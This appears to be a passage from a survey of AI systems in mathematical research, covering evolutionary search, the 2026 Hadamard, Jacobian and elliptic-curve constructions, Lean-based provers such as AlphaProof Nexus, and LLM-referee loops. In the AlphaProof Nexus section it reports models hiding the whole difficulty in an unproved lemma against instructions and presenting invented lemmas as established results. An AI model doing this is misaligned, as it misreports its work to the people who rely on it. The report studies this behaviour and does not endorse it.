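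Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, against about ten for ShinkaEvolve. The comparison is limited because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and $20 is a small budget. In the 11-dimensional kissing problem, AlphaEvolve had arranged 593 spheres, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so its lead does not show that evolutionary search produced the better result.

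How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. For one inequality in analysis, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three tested methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve reached a previously published circle-packing result in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three without it.

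*CodeEvolve* (2025) gives some evidence that elaborate search helps. It used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, to pack circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. With 26 circles, a naive baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. Evolution may help more when the model is weaker or when good solutions need many small improvements, but neither study tests this directly.

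So at small budgets, it is unclear whether elaborate search helps enough to justify its complexity. The evidence that the scoring program helps is stronger. Independent sampling often does as well as the more complicated system, even though the model never sees a score. On those problems, most of the benefit seems to come from using scores to select the best of many attempts, and a smaller part from showing the model how earlier attempts scored. The programs the model writes can also compute scores inside their own searches, so a single sample may check thousands of guesses.

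### Constructions found in 2026

Researchers still use evolutionary search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), for instance, built on an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to find matrices with many 1s that avoid certain patterns. But three of the most prominent constructions of 2026 came from mathematicians working directly with Claude. These show what people and a model can find together, but no matched run tested what either would have found alone.

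On 12 August, Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle announced twelve Hadamard matrices, including one of order 668, that together filled in every order below 2000 for which no matrix had been known. Order 668 had been the smallest such order since 2005, when mathematicians constructed a matrix of order 428. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) checked all twelve in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, and also built matrices at sixteen orders that were open in the published literature. They list 95 orders up to 10,000 for which no Hadamard matrix is known. The announcement names Claude as a fourth author. *A computational framework for multidimensional loop-cocyclic Hadamard matrices* (2026) cites both the announcement and Epoch AI's provisional description of order 668 as solved by "AI-human collaboration".

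The second construction disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point to another point using polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map can be undone near every point, and the conjecture held that a single polynomial map could then undo it everywhere. On 19 July Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it out. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

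```
f1 = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f2 = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f3 = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). The points are (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The first is easy to check because x and y are zero. At the second, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so f1 is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and f2 and f3 are 0.

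Liu reports that the proof checker Isabelle confirmed the counterexample within a day. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) recounts that Gallagher found an infinite family of similar maps the next day, and that three days later Speyer explained the map geometrically, as sweeping out the tangent lines of a plane curve.

The third case is a series of records for elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. A rational point is a solution in which x and y are both fractions. Drawing lines through known rational points produces new ones. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate the infinite families of rational points. Nobody knows whether ranks have a maximum.

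| Rank at least | Announced | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | May 2006 | Elkies |
| 29 | August 2024 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| 30 | 20 August 2026 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| 31 | 23 August 2026 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| 32 | October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li |

Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* had posed rank 30 as a challenge for AI. An answer had to contain the curve's coefficients and the x-coordinates of 30 independent rational points. A program could reconstruct the y-coordinates and check the answer, but specialists had failed to find one. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell used a relatively simple prompt and an unreleased version of Claude. They also knew the field well, so they may still have made expert choices outside the prompt.

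Mathematicians were already using a form of generate-and-check to set the earlier records. In 2006 Noam Elkies found a surface that can be sliced into infinitely many elliptic curves, almost all of rank at least 17. He used a quick calculation to pick out the curves most likely to have an unusually high rank, then examined those one by one (Quanta Magazine, 2024). The rank-29 curve came from the same surface, where a search found 12 independent points beyond the guaranteed 17 (Simons Collaboration, *Record breaking elliptic curve*, 2024).

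It is less clear how far the 2026 records depend on this technique. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* attributed the rise from 29 to 32 to AI-assisted searches using Elkies's 2006 technique. But Elkies checked in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026) that Claude's curves of rank 30 and 31 are not in the family he had searched. He added that, as of 25 August, Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method. Both accounts could be right if Claude applied the same technique to a different surface.

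Claude may not have been the first to reach rank 30. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) dates a rank-30 curve by Elkies and Klagsbrun to 2025, while Elkies calls Claude's the first published one. Elkies and Klagsbrun, this time with Samuel Li, held the record again by 17 October, when theHigherGeometer (2026) posted the rank-32 curve on Mastodon.

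### Which questions an object can answer

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch needs a fast scoring program, a score that shows degrees of improvement, and a part of the program that the model can work on separately. They exclude theorem proving because they see no suitable score for an unfinished proof.

The Jacobian counterexample would also have been difficult for FunSearch. A program can easily check a finished counterexample, but a score for near misses is hard to design. Many polynomial maps have a constant Jacobian determinant, and the familiar ones are all invertible, so a constant determinant is little evidence that a map is close to a counterexample. Stronger models may therefore need less help from a graded score, although the answer still has to be an object that someone can check.

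Finding a valid object may settle only part of a question. A Hadamard matrix of order 668 proves that one exists at that order, but the Hadamard conjecture covers every multiple of 4, so no finite list of matrices can prove it. The 32 points on Dujella's page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) prove that the curve's rank is at least 32, but showing that it is exactly 32 currently relies on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which is still open. By contrast, one counterexample was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture, because the conjecture made a claim about every map. The same counterexample works in all higher dimensions, since the extra coordinates can be left unchanged. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, where a search might find a counterexample if it is false but cannot prove it if it is true.

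## Experiments with formal proof checkers: searching for proofs

Lean does not score unfinished proofs, so a system that searches for proofs needs another way to tell which attempts are worth continuing. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trains a network to estimate this. The company's later system, AlphaProof Nexus, relies mainly on a general language model that reads Lean's error messages. Almost all experiments on such systems make Lean available throughout, so they compare ways of using a proof checker. The closest they come to testing a model alone is having it write each proof from scratch for Lean to accept or reject.

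### AlphaProof

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A position is Lean's current list of hypotheses and goals, and a move is a tactic, a short command that changes the list. In Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, one tactic can define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, and the remaining goal is to show that p is greater than n. Lean carries out each tactic and returns the new position. The game ends when no goals remain or time runs out.

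A network with 3 billion parameters takes the current proof state and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how much of the proof is left. A tree search then tries the suggestions, mostly exploring the branches with the best estimates. Each tactic subtracts one point until Lean confirms that the proof is complete, so shorter proofs score higher and merely looking plausible earns no points. If a goal splits into two parts that need three and five more tactics, the score is −5, not −8, because only the longer branch counts.

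AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib. In the main phase, AlphaProof practiced on formal problems, and it needed far more of them than people had produced. A version of Google's Gemini model therefore translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Translation errors did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement. This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

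When a problem is too hard, a generator can write variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, for AlphaProof to train on. On past Olympiad problems and a set of university competition problems, increasing the search from two minutes on one chip to 12 TPU-hours raised the solve rate by more than 10 percentage points. Training on variants raised it by another 15 points, but used hundreds of TPU-days per problem.

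Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including one that only five contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The result showed that this kind of search could find difficult proofs, but the problems already had solutions.

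### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) turned to problems without known solutions. In the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a Lean file with a theorem and the word "sorry" in place of its proof. The model reasons in ordinary language and edits the file. Lean compiles each edit and returns any error messages to the model. If the proof still has gaps at the end of a session, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file. A separate program checks that the final proof is complete and that the theorem has not changed.

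The full version can also send small goals to AlphaProof, and it runs several copies of the model that share a store of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks these proofs by clarity, plausibility and novelty. The system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and returns most often to proofs with high ratings. This supplies the graded score that the FunSearch researchers thought theorem proving lacked, although the score is based only on a language model's assessment of the proofs.

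Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had put into Lean by early February 2026. It proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The OEIS conjectures were a favourable sample, because Gemini had picked 500 from 2,649 partly for their suitability for automated proving. Gemini also wrote the formal statements. To guard against errors in them, the agent had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the right sequence before it could try the conjecture.

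Adamczewski and Bloom later pointed out that the nine statements come from seven problems, and that only four of those were unambiguously resolved. The third part of problem 12 is still open, the proof for problem 138 settles only a variant, and the answer to part of problem 741 depends on what "density" means.

Problem 125 is one of the four. A is the set of whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B is the set that does the same in base 4. The question, from 1996, was whether sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed fraction of the numbers up to N, however large N becomes. The agent proved that they do not. The proof uses a power of 3 and a power of 4 that are nearly equal, both close to M. Splitting off the last digits of the two numbers turns each sum into roughly M times a smaller sum of the same kind, plus a remainder. The digits from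 A contribute at most about M/2 to the remainder and those from B at most about M/3, so the remainder never exceeds about 5M/6. Going from N to M × N therefore multiplies the fraction by at most about 5/6, and repeating this brings it towards zero.

In a sample of unsolved problems, the highest-rated unfinished proofs often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. The model did this even when told not to. Other proofs relied on lemmas that the model had invented but described as established results. Lean couldn't supply the missing mathematics, but it marks every gap, so none of these attempts could pass as a solution. Occasionally, having to fill every gap improves a proof. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, repaired an error in a ChatGPT proof while formalizing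 it, before the human authors knew of the error.

### Whether the full system was needed

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler systems on the nine statements that the full version had proved. The basic loop proved all nine. Compared with it, the full version cost between a fifth and a half as much on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the others. AlphaProof on its own proved none of them, even with about 64 TPU-hours per problem. The basic loop also proved none with either of two smaller Gemini models in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro, given 100 attempts per problem and a limit of 24 hours. The smaller models received the same feedback from Lean, so a checker evidently cannot make up for a model that is too weak.

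This comparison probably favors the full version. The nine statements were chosen because the full version had proved them, and nobody ran the basic loop on the other 344, some of which it might have solved. The stated cost per problem also excludes most of the cost of finding the few problems the system could solve. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in later tests on the integer-sequence conjectures, subagents and a library of papers gave no advantage over a basic agent.

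The team chose the complicated design because simple loops did badly on competition problems when they planned the work. They attribute the basic loop's success to better language models and to Lean's feedback. The smaller models' failure supports the first explanation. The second is plausible, but none of their comparisons tests Gemini 3.1 Pro without the feedback.

Their remark that most Erdős problems remained out of reach has also quickly become outdated. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark contains 68 especially hard Erdős problems, all of which were open in August. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them.

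### What an error message is worth

Besides accepting or rejecting a proof, Lean returns messages that may identify a natural number where the proof needs a real number, or show the goal that an automated tactic could not prove. *OProver* (2026) describes a prover that passes these messages to the model unedited, because a repair often depends on the exact names, types and goals in them.

Acharya and colleagues give a short example from VERITAS. The theorem is Fermat's little theorem: if p is prime, then p divides aᵖ − a. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote two steps that Lean accepted, followed by this line, which rewrites the goal using facts from Mathlib:

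```
rw [← ZMod.natCast_eq_zero_iff_dvd, Nat.cast_sub hle]
```

Lean replied that the first name was an unknown constant. VERITAS searched Mathlib for similar names and showed them to the model, which then finished the proof with five rewrites, split here into three lines:

```
rw [← ZMod.natCast_eq_zero_iff]
rw [Nat.cast_sub hle, Nat.cast_pow]
rw [ZMod.pow_card, sub_self]
```

The first fact turns "p divides aᵖ − a" into "aᵖ − a is zero modulo p". The next two carry the subtraction and the power into arithmetic modulo p, where the fourth replaces aᵖ with a and the last reduces a − a to zero. The failed attempt already contained the main idea, and Mathlib already contained the main fact, so the message only corrected a name. Haiku failed to prove 69 theorems in its first five attempts. On 14 of them, an attempt used a name that did not exist, and on 46, an attempt stopped at arithmetic that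 Lean's automation could not complete.

VERITAS proved only four or five fewer theorems when the model could not see Lean's error messages, but this is weak evidence of how much the messages help. The loss of five, with a second model, GPT-6 Luna, could be chance. Even with the messages hidden, VERITAS used the position of each error to save the valid beginning of the proof and showed the model the remaining goal, so the experiment did not compare detailed messages with a bare pass or fail.

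Those other uses of Lean's output may matter more. VERITAS proved 37 theorems that Haiku's first five attempts had not. It proved ten of them before asking the model for anything new, by trying standard automated tactics where the failed proofs had stopped. With Luna, this method accounted for 17 of the 53 added theorems. A system that kept only Lean's verdict would have discarded these nearly correct proofs. Allowing more than one round of new attempts added eight theorems with Haiku and 13 with Luna.

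A fairer test would also compare the search with fresh attempts costing the same amount, which Acharya and colleagues did not do. The search with Haiku cost $0.77, enough for roughly 20 more attempts at each of the 69 theorems at the average price of the first five.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran a similar experiment on two smaller models, Qwen3.6-27B and the specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. They took competition problems that each model had failed and gave that model four new attempts at each, varying the information it was given. Lean checked every attempt.

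| What the model sees | Solved by Qwen, of 167 | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the theorem and an instruction to prove it | 45 | 34 |
| A notice of failure and the error message | 41 | 30 |
| A notice, the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| A notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |

When Qwen was shown the failed proof, adding the error message raised the total from 18 to 40. A message from an unrelated problem raised it only to 26 or 27, so the content mattered. But the message only made up for the loss caused by showing the failed proof. Much of this effect came from proofs in the obsolete syntax of Lean 3, which the message helped Qwen to recognise. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from the message. After seeing its failed proof, it reproduced that proof in about 61% of its attempts.

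Li and Li also gave each model up to 64 attempts at 11 problems. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of its runs when its prompt included its earlier proofs and errors, and in 62.8% when it started over each time, though with so few problems the difference could be chance. For DeepSeek-Prover, the figures were 24.5% and 75.3%, a gap too large to dismiss. Fresh attempts also used much shorter prompts, averaging 115 tokens for Qwen, compared with about 9,100 when the earlier work was included.

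These results are compatible with the gains from VERITAS because the two experiments use failed proofs differently. VERITAS keeps the steps that Lean has confirmed and asks the model to continue from the remaining goal, while Li and Li showed the model the whole failed proof. Li and Li also used smaller models and ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for failures in proofs about software: feedback helps only when the harness can turn it into an intermediate state that the model can repair. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) describes training models directly in repair, by putting plausible errors into correct proofs and having the models fix them using Lean's messages.

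### Finding the answer before proving it

Many problems require finding a value, such as the largest n with some property, but Lean can only check a proof once the statement is complete, so benchmarks often include the answer in the statement. In the harder version, which *Discover and Prove* (2026) calls Hard Mode, the system has to find the answer itself.

The *Discover and Prove* system uses two open models. GPT-OSS-120B works out the answer in ordinary language and can check and correct itself up to 30 times. A specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, then tries to prove in Lean that the answer is right. A wrong answer makes the theorem false, so Lean will not accept any proof of it. If the prover finds no proof, however, the answer may be wrong or the proof may be too hard to find.

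On CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, the system solved ten in Hard Mode, against eight for the previous best. This compares whole systems, so the improvement may not come from the division of labour. A comparison with Goedel-Prover-V2 on two other benchmarks is more informative. The combined system did almost as well in Hard Mode as Goedel-Prover-V2 did when given the answers. Having to find the answers apparently lowered the scores only slightly on those benchmarks, and most of the remaining difficulty lay in the proofs.

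The same division of labor can work on open problems. Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus first solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones. Approximate numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample, the researchers stated it in Lean, and the agent proved that it worked.

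In a problem from optimization, researchers let AlphaProof Nexus change an algorithm's step schedule while it searched for a proof. The agent found a new schedule and a proof that the algorithm's error after t steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, a faster rate than anyone had proved before. Lean checked the agent's choice of schedule as well as the argument for it.

### Whether training moves the ability into the model

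A model trained on Lean's feedback might learn to avoid the mistakes Lean would catch, and so need less checking later. AlphaProof's training record supports this. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search on each, a rate earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. Training greatly reduced the search needed, but AlphaProof still needs Lean to carry out every tactic and return the new proof state.

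Researchers disagree about what this kind of training adds. Some think the original model could already produce the right proofs, but only rarely, and that training makes them common. Others think training produces proofs the original model would never have found. Researchers usually test this by giving both models many attempts. If the original model then proves as many theorems as the trained one, training has only made existing ability easier to elicit.

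In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two small provers to use Lean's responses while reasoning. With 128 attempts per problem, success on a standard set of competition problems rose by 3.2% for one and 2.0% for the other. A gain that persists at 128 attempts may reflect new ability, but 128 attempts are too few to rule out that training only made the models more likely to find proofs they could already produce. A model that finds a proof once in 1,000 attempts has a 12% chance of finding it within 128. If training raises its rate to one in 50, the chance becomes 92%.

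AlphaProof's improvement is harder to explain as elicitation, because the earlier versions fell short even with much more search, though they might have caught up with more still. Its extra training on problem variants is less informative. With that training, AlphaProof solved problems that it had not solved with 12 TPU-hours of search, but the training used hundreds of times as much computation, so the gain might have come from the added computation rather than learning.

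There is also evidence that specialised training with a checker doesn't carry over well to new kinds of problem. AlphaProof, which was trained on tens of millions of Lean statements, proved none of the nine Erdős statements by itself, while Gemini, a general model, proved all nine in a simple loop. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaProof ran without training on variants of the nine statements, and Gemini may also have been trained on problems with checkable answers.

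Better models seem to gain less from a checker, whatever made them better. In the VERITAS experiment, Haiku was 10.6 percentage points ahead of Luna after five attempts each, but only 4.1 points ahead once both could use the search. This may be partly because Haiku had fewer theorems left to solve.

An experiment would have to remove Lean after training to show that the model itself had gained the ability. *VeriLogic* (2026) comes closer to this than the other studies because it uses Lean to train models on logic problems written in ordinary language. Accuracy improved on six sets of logic problems with three models. But the method also uses Lean's feedback to repair failed proofs, so the improvement may not come from training alone. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, giving Lean's verdicts to only one, and then compare the proofs each writes without Lean.

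## Comparisons of a model alone with the same model in a checking loop

Few published comparisons run a model on the same research problem with and without a checker, and most of those use another language model instead of Lean to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that Thang Luong of Google DeepMind explained this choice in May by saying that researchers could formalize only a handful of problems and needed natural language for the rest. The simplest loop of this kind needs no special software. Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, who used ChatGPT to solve several Erdős problems, fed each proof back into the chatbot, asked it to find its own errors, and repeated this until it responded that the proof looked correct.

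Liu collects comparisons for four more elaborate systems, called Rethlas, Danus, Pharos and OSVerify. Liu helped develop all four, so most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. In these comparisons, a model "alone" usually means a model used through its web interface, with search and code tools and sometimes repeated prompting by people.

### Language models as referees

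*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rethlas, in which one agent writes proofs and another referees them. The refereeing agent returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair, and the writing agent revises the proof until both lists are empty. The writing agent has access to its earlier work, so it can build on partial progress. The refereeing agent starts afresh with each draft and receives only the draft and its references, so the reasoning that produced the draft cannot influence its review.

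*Danus* (Liu, Gao et al., 2026) puts several Rethlas author agents to work on one problem. Each worker proves a small claim and submits it to the verifier. If the verifier accepts the proof, the claim becomes a "fact" that any worker can use without proving it again. Every fact lists the facts its proof uses, so if one turns out to be wrong, the system can remove it and everything built on it. The lead agent cannot add facts, and workers cannot approve their own proofs. Pharos keeps this graph of facts but gives each worker a harder claim and one to two hours to work on it, compared with about ten minutes in Danus. It also keeps a "route board", a record of which approaches are making progress and which have stalled.

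*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system designed only to check proofs. One agent splits a proof in two and then splits each half again. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part, always with the full text available. Another agent judges each suspected error 16 times, calling it imaginary, minor or serious. The proof's score is the largest share of "serious" votes that any one suspected error receives. If one error gets 12 such votes and another gets 3, the score is 12/16, or 0.75. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold, because a single serious error invalidates a proof.

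### The paired results

The table lists six comparisons, five from Liu's notes and one, on the Matryoshka numbers, from the Danus paper.

| Problem | Model alone | In a checking loop |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugacy in algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: proof in 44 minutes |
| Roots of matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished after two prompts | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 4 h 59 min |
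| Growth of the Matryoshka numbers | GPT-5.5 Pro: no meaningful result | Danus with GPT-5.5 workers: proof in about 90 minutes |
| Tangent classes of matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no solution | Danus with GPT-5.5 workers: solution in about five days |
| Miyaoka–Mori criterion | GPT-6 Astra Pro with expert guidance: no proof | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: new proof in 19 h 57 min |
| Manin constant conjecture | GPT-6 Astra: proof after many rounds of prompting | Rethlas with GPT-6 Astra, checked by OSVerify: proof without guidance |

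The algebraic-group problem, which came from the mathematician Brian Conrad, concerns groups defined by polynomial equations over a field k, which is a number system such as the fractions. Two one-parameter subgroups are conjugate if some element g of the group turns one into the other by replacing each x with gxg⁻¹. Rethlas proved that if two such subgroups become conjugate when g may come from a larger field, they are already conjugate over k. GPT-5.5 wrote the proof and the older GPT-5.4 refereed it. GPT-5.5 Pro failed on the problem alone, even though the Danus team considers it stronger at mathematics than GPT-5.5.

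The referee missed a citation error. One step of the proof needs a theorem from a copyrighted book that Rethlas could not open. Rethlas instead cited a theorem from a survey, but that theorem does not include the required claim. Ju and colleagues still count the proof as correct apart from the citation, because the book contains the needed theorem.

The Matryoshka numbers are the simplest case to interpret. They begin 1, 2, 10, 72, and each one comes from the earlier ones by the rule

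aₙ = the sum of (k + 1) × aₖ × aₙ₋ₖ for k from 1 to n − 1.

For n = 3 this gives 2 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 1 = 10. The conjecture was that aₙ / (n! × n⁴) approaches a constant near 0.0054283. Danus proved this and showed that the constant lies between 0.00542831750 and 0.00542831848. It used five workers and received no mathematical hints.

### What else differed

The systems differ from a model alone in much more than having a verifier, including how much work they do. On the tangent-class problem, Danus ran seven workers for about 50 active hours, or up to 350 worker-hours. Rethlas, which also has a verifier, failed on the same problem three times. Liu gives one to five hours as typical for a Rethlas run, so three typical runs would take at most 15 hours. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how Danus organises its models, since both systems used the same workers and verifier.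 But Danus also had Claude Opus 4.8 as its leader and consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times, and the extra hours alone might explain a good deal of the difference.

Rethlas also has a tool that a chat window lacks, a search engine covering about 13.6 million mathematical statements. In 2014 D. D. Anderson asked whether a certain property of rings implies a stronger one. Rethlas found a counterexample in about 45 minutes, which depended on a technical theorem found by the search engine. A companion system later confirmed the argument in Lean. In a case like this, better search may have contributed as much as the referee.

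The experts' guidance in the Miyaoka–Mori comparison may have been a handicap. Pharos reproved a 1986 result of Miyaoka and Mori, which gives a condition under which every point of a curve also lies on a rational curve, one that ratios of polynomials can trace out. The new proof avoids the classical proof's detour through number systems in which some prime equals zero. Liu describes the result less exactly, as a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, which was already a theorem. Guo and Xie (2026), in *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle*, recall that they had been looking for a proof by analysis, and that earlier conversations with AI systems had led to several unsuccessful attempts. They may have steered the model towards the wrong kind of argument. They meant to give Pharos the records of those attempts, but the files were accidentally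 left out, so it started with only the problem.

The Pharos team then repeated the run with the experts' notes included. Pharos reached essentially the same proof in 11 h 38 min instead of 19 h 57 min. The proof used none of the directions the experts had suggested. Pharos tested them in the first hour and found counterexamples showing where each one failed, which helped it identify the remaining obstacle much sooner. Expert advice can evidently be useful even when it is wrong, though some of the difference could be luck, since there was only one run of each kind.

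The choice of problems also favours the combined systems. Liu and his collaborators tried the tangent-class problem after its author, Ronnie Cheng, mentioned that GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove his main results. A problem chosen because the model alone had failed on it cannot show how often the model alone fails. The Danus paper describes its six cases as a selection, so there could be other problems on which Danus failed altogether. Human help also varied among the six. On a problem about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers), Danus solved three of five cases and stalled on the other two until an expert suggested a method.

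The Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for over 50 years, is the clearest case in which the loop was not necessary. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) reports that Ping Nie, who had never studied number theory, first obtained the proof by prompting general-purpose models. Rethlas with OSVerify later reproduced essentially the same proof automatically. So did Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, which had no separate referee. Yiyang Wang gave it a single instruction to prove the result, and the paper reports that it did so quickly. Wang had first asked it questions about a related paper, which may have helped.

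The solutions have held up well. Experts checked the Danus proofs, and a team of agents translated the main theorem and eight key steps of the Pharos proof into Lean, at a cost of almost $50,000. So complete systems have solved research problems that a similar or stronger model had failed to solve through a chat window. This is good evidence that the harness mattered for the models of mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that the verifier did, because no comparison removes the verifier while keeping the tools and the hours the same.

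The verifier made failure easier to recognise. GPT-5.5 Pro answered the algebraic-group question with a wrong proof. In Rethlas's three failed attempts on tangent classes, its own referee rejected the final drafts, so a mathematician could ignore them without reading them.

### Why Liu thinks one loop is not enough

Liu argues that a single author and referee soon reach their limits, however good the referee is. Rethlas mostly follows one hypothesis at a time, while a mathematician collects many small results and changes strategy as they come in. Rethlas keeps its proof in a single document, so two agents cannot safely edit it at once, and it cannot easily hold several approaches that borrow from one another. The author also rereads the whole draft in every round, even the proofs of lemmas when it needs only their statements, and this extra text makes it less reliable.

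During its run, Pharos tried seven main approaches and divided them into 30 narrower ones. Its verifier issued 382 verdicts, 97 of them rejections, and its fact graph ended with 273 facts. The final proof uses four of them. One of the four came from an approach that otherwise failed, and a different worker found it in the graph and built on it. The remaining 269 facts were still of some use, because the failures helped the lead agent decide what to try next.

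A graph like this needs a very accurate verifier. The Danus paper counts 664 facts behind the tangent-class theorem, though Liu's notes give 499. If each of the 664 had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be 0.999⁶⁶⁴, or about 51%. With an error rate of one in a hundred, it would be about 0.1%. The authors who checked the finished paper found one lemma without a valid justification, and it turned out to be true. That suggests the verifier is accurate, but the large majority of facts never reached a paper and probably received much less scrutiny.

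Adding agents does not help when none of them produces the necessary idea. Liu and colleagues report that Danus then keeps collecting shallow results without making progress until a person supplies what is missing. Liu now recommends Danus only for weaker models, because breaking a problem into tiny steps has been seen to hold stronger models back.

### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

Comparisons on a few chosen problems do not show how often a checking loop succeeds. Google DeepMind tried Aletheia, a system built on its Gemini model that writes, checks and revises proofs in prose, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The study reports 13 problems resolved, but Liu credits Aletheia with solving only four open problems autonomously. A problem may be listed as open only because the list's maintainers do not know of a solution. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Solvers to Research*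 that the study separates contributions that involve existing literature from other kinds of progress.

Solving 13 of 700 problems gives a rate of 1.9%, which is a poor measure of the system's success because the 13 include both old proofs it found and new ones it discovered. It is also unknown how many of the 700 problems were within reach. Some may need theories that do not exist yet, and others may be badly stated or easy but neglected. The same system could therefore score far higher or lower on another list.

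A mathematician deciding whether to read one of Aletheia's proofs needs to know what fraction of the answers passed by the verifier are correct. If the verifier had passed 20 answers and 13 were correct, they would be worth reading. If it had passed 400 and only 13, or about 3%, were correct, experts would spend nearly all their time on wrong proofs. Both cases would give the same 13 out of 700. Neither fraction measures how much the verifier helped find the proofs. Measuring that would require running Gemini on the same problems without the verifier.

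### Errors that other reviewers missed

The fairest tests in this group concern checking proofs rather than finding them. Extra computation alone does not explain OSVerify's lead over majority voting on the First Proof solutions. When Nie and colleagues gave both methods the same model and number of tokens, and kept the 5% limit on rejecting valid solutions, OSVerify caught more of the invalid ones at every token budget.

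The method works because confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. When the same weak model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whole proofs, it rated a random invalid proof as more suspect than a random valid one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it judged specific suspected errors, it picked out the serious one from a random pair of one serious and one non-serious suspected error 90% of the time.

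The test included only 35 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allowed each method to reject just one of them. The researchers also set the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring. By the formula for false acceptances, catching 58% of the invalid proofs multiplies the odds that an accepted proof is correct by only about 2.3, so when correct proofs are rare, most accepted proofs would still be wrong.

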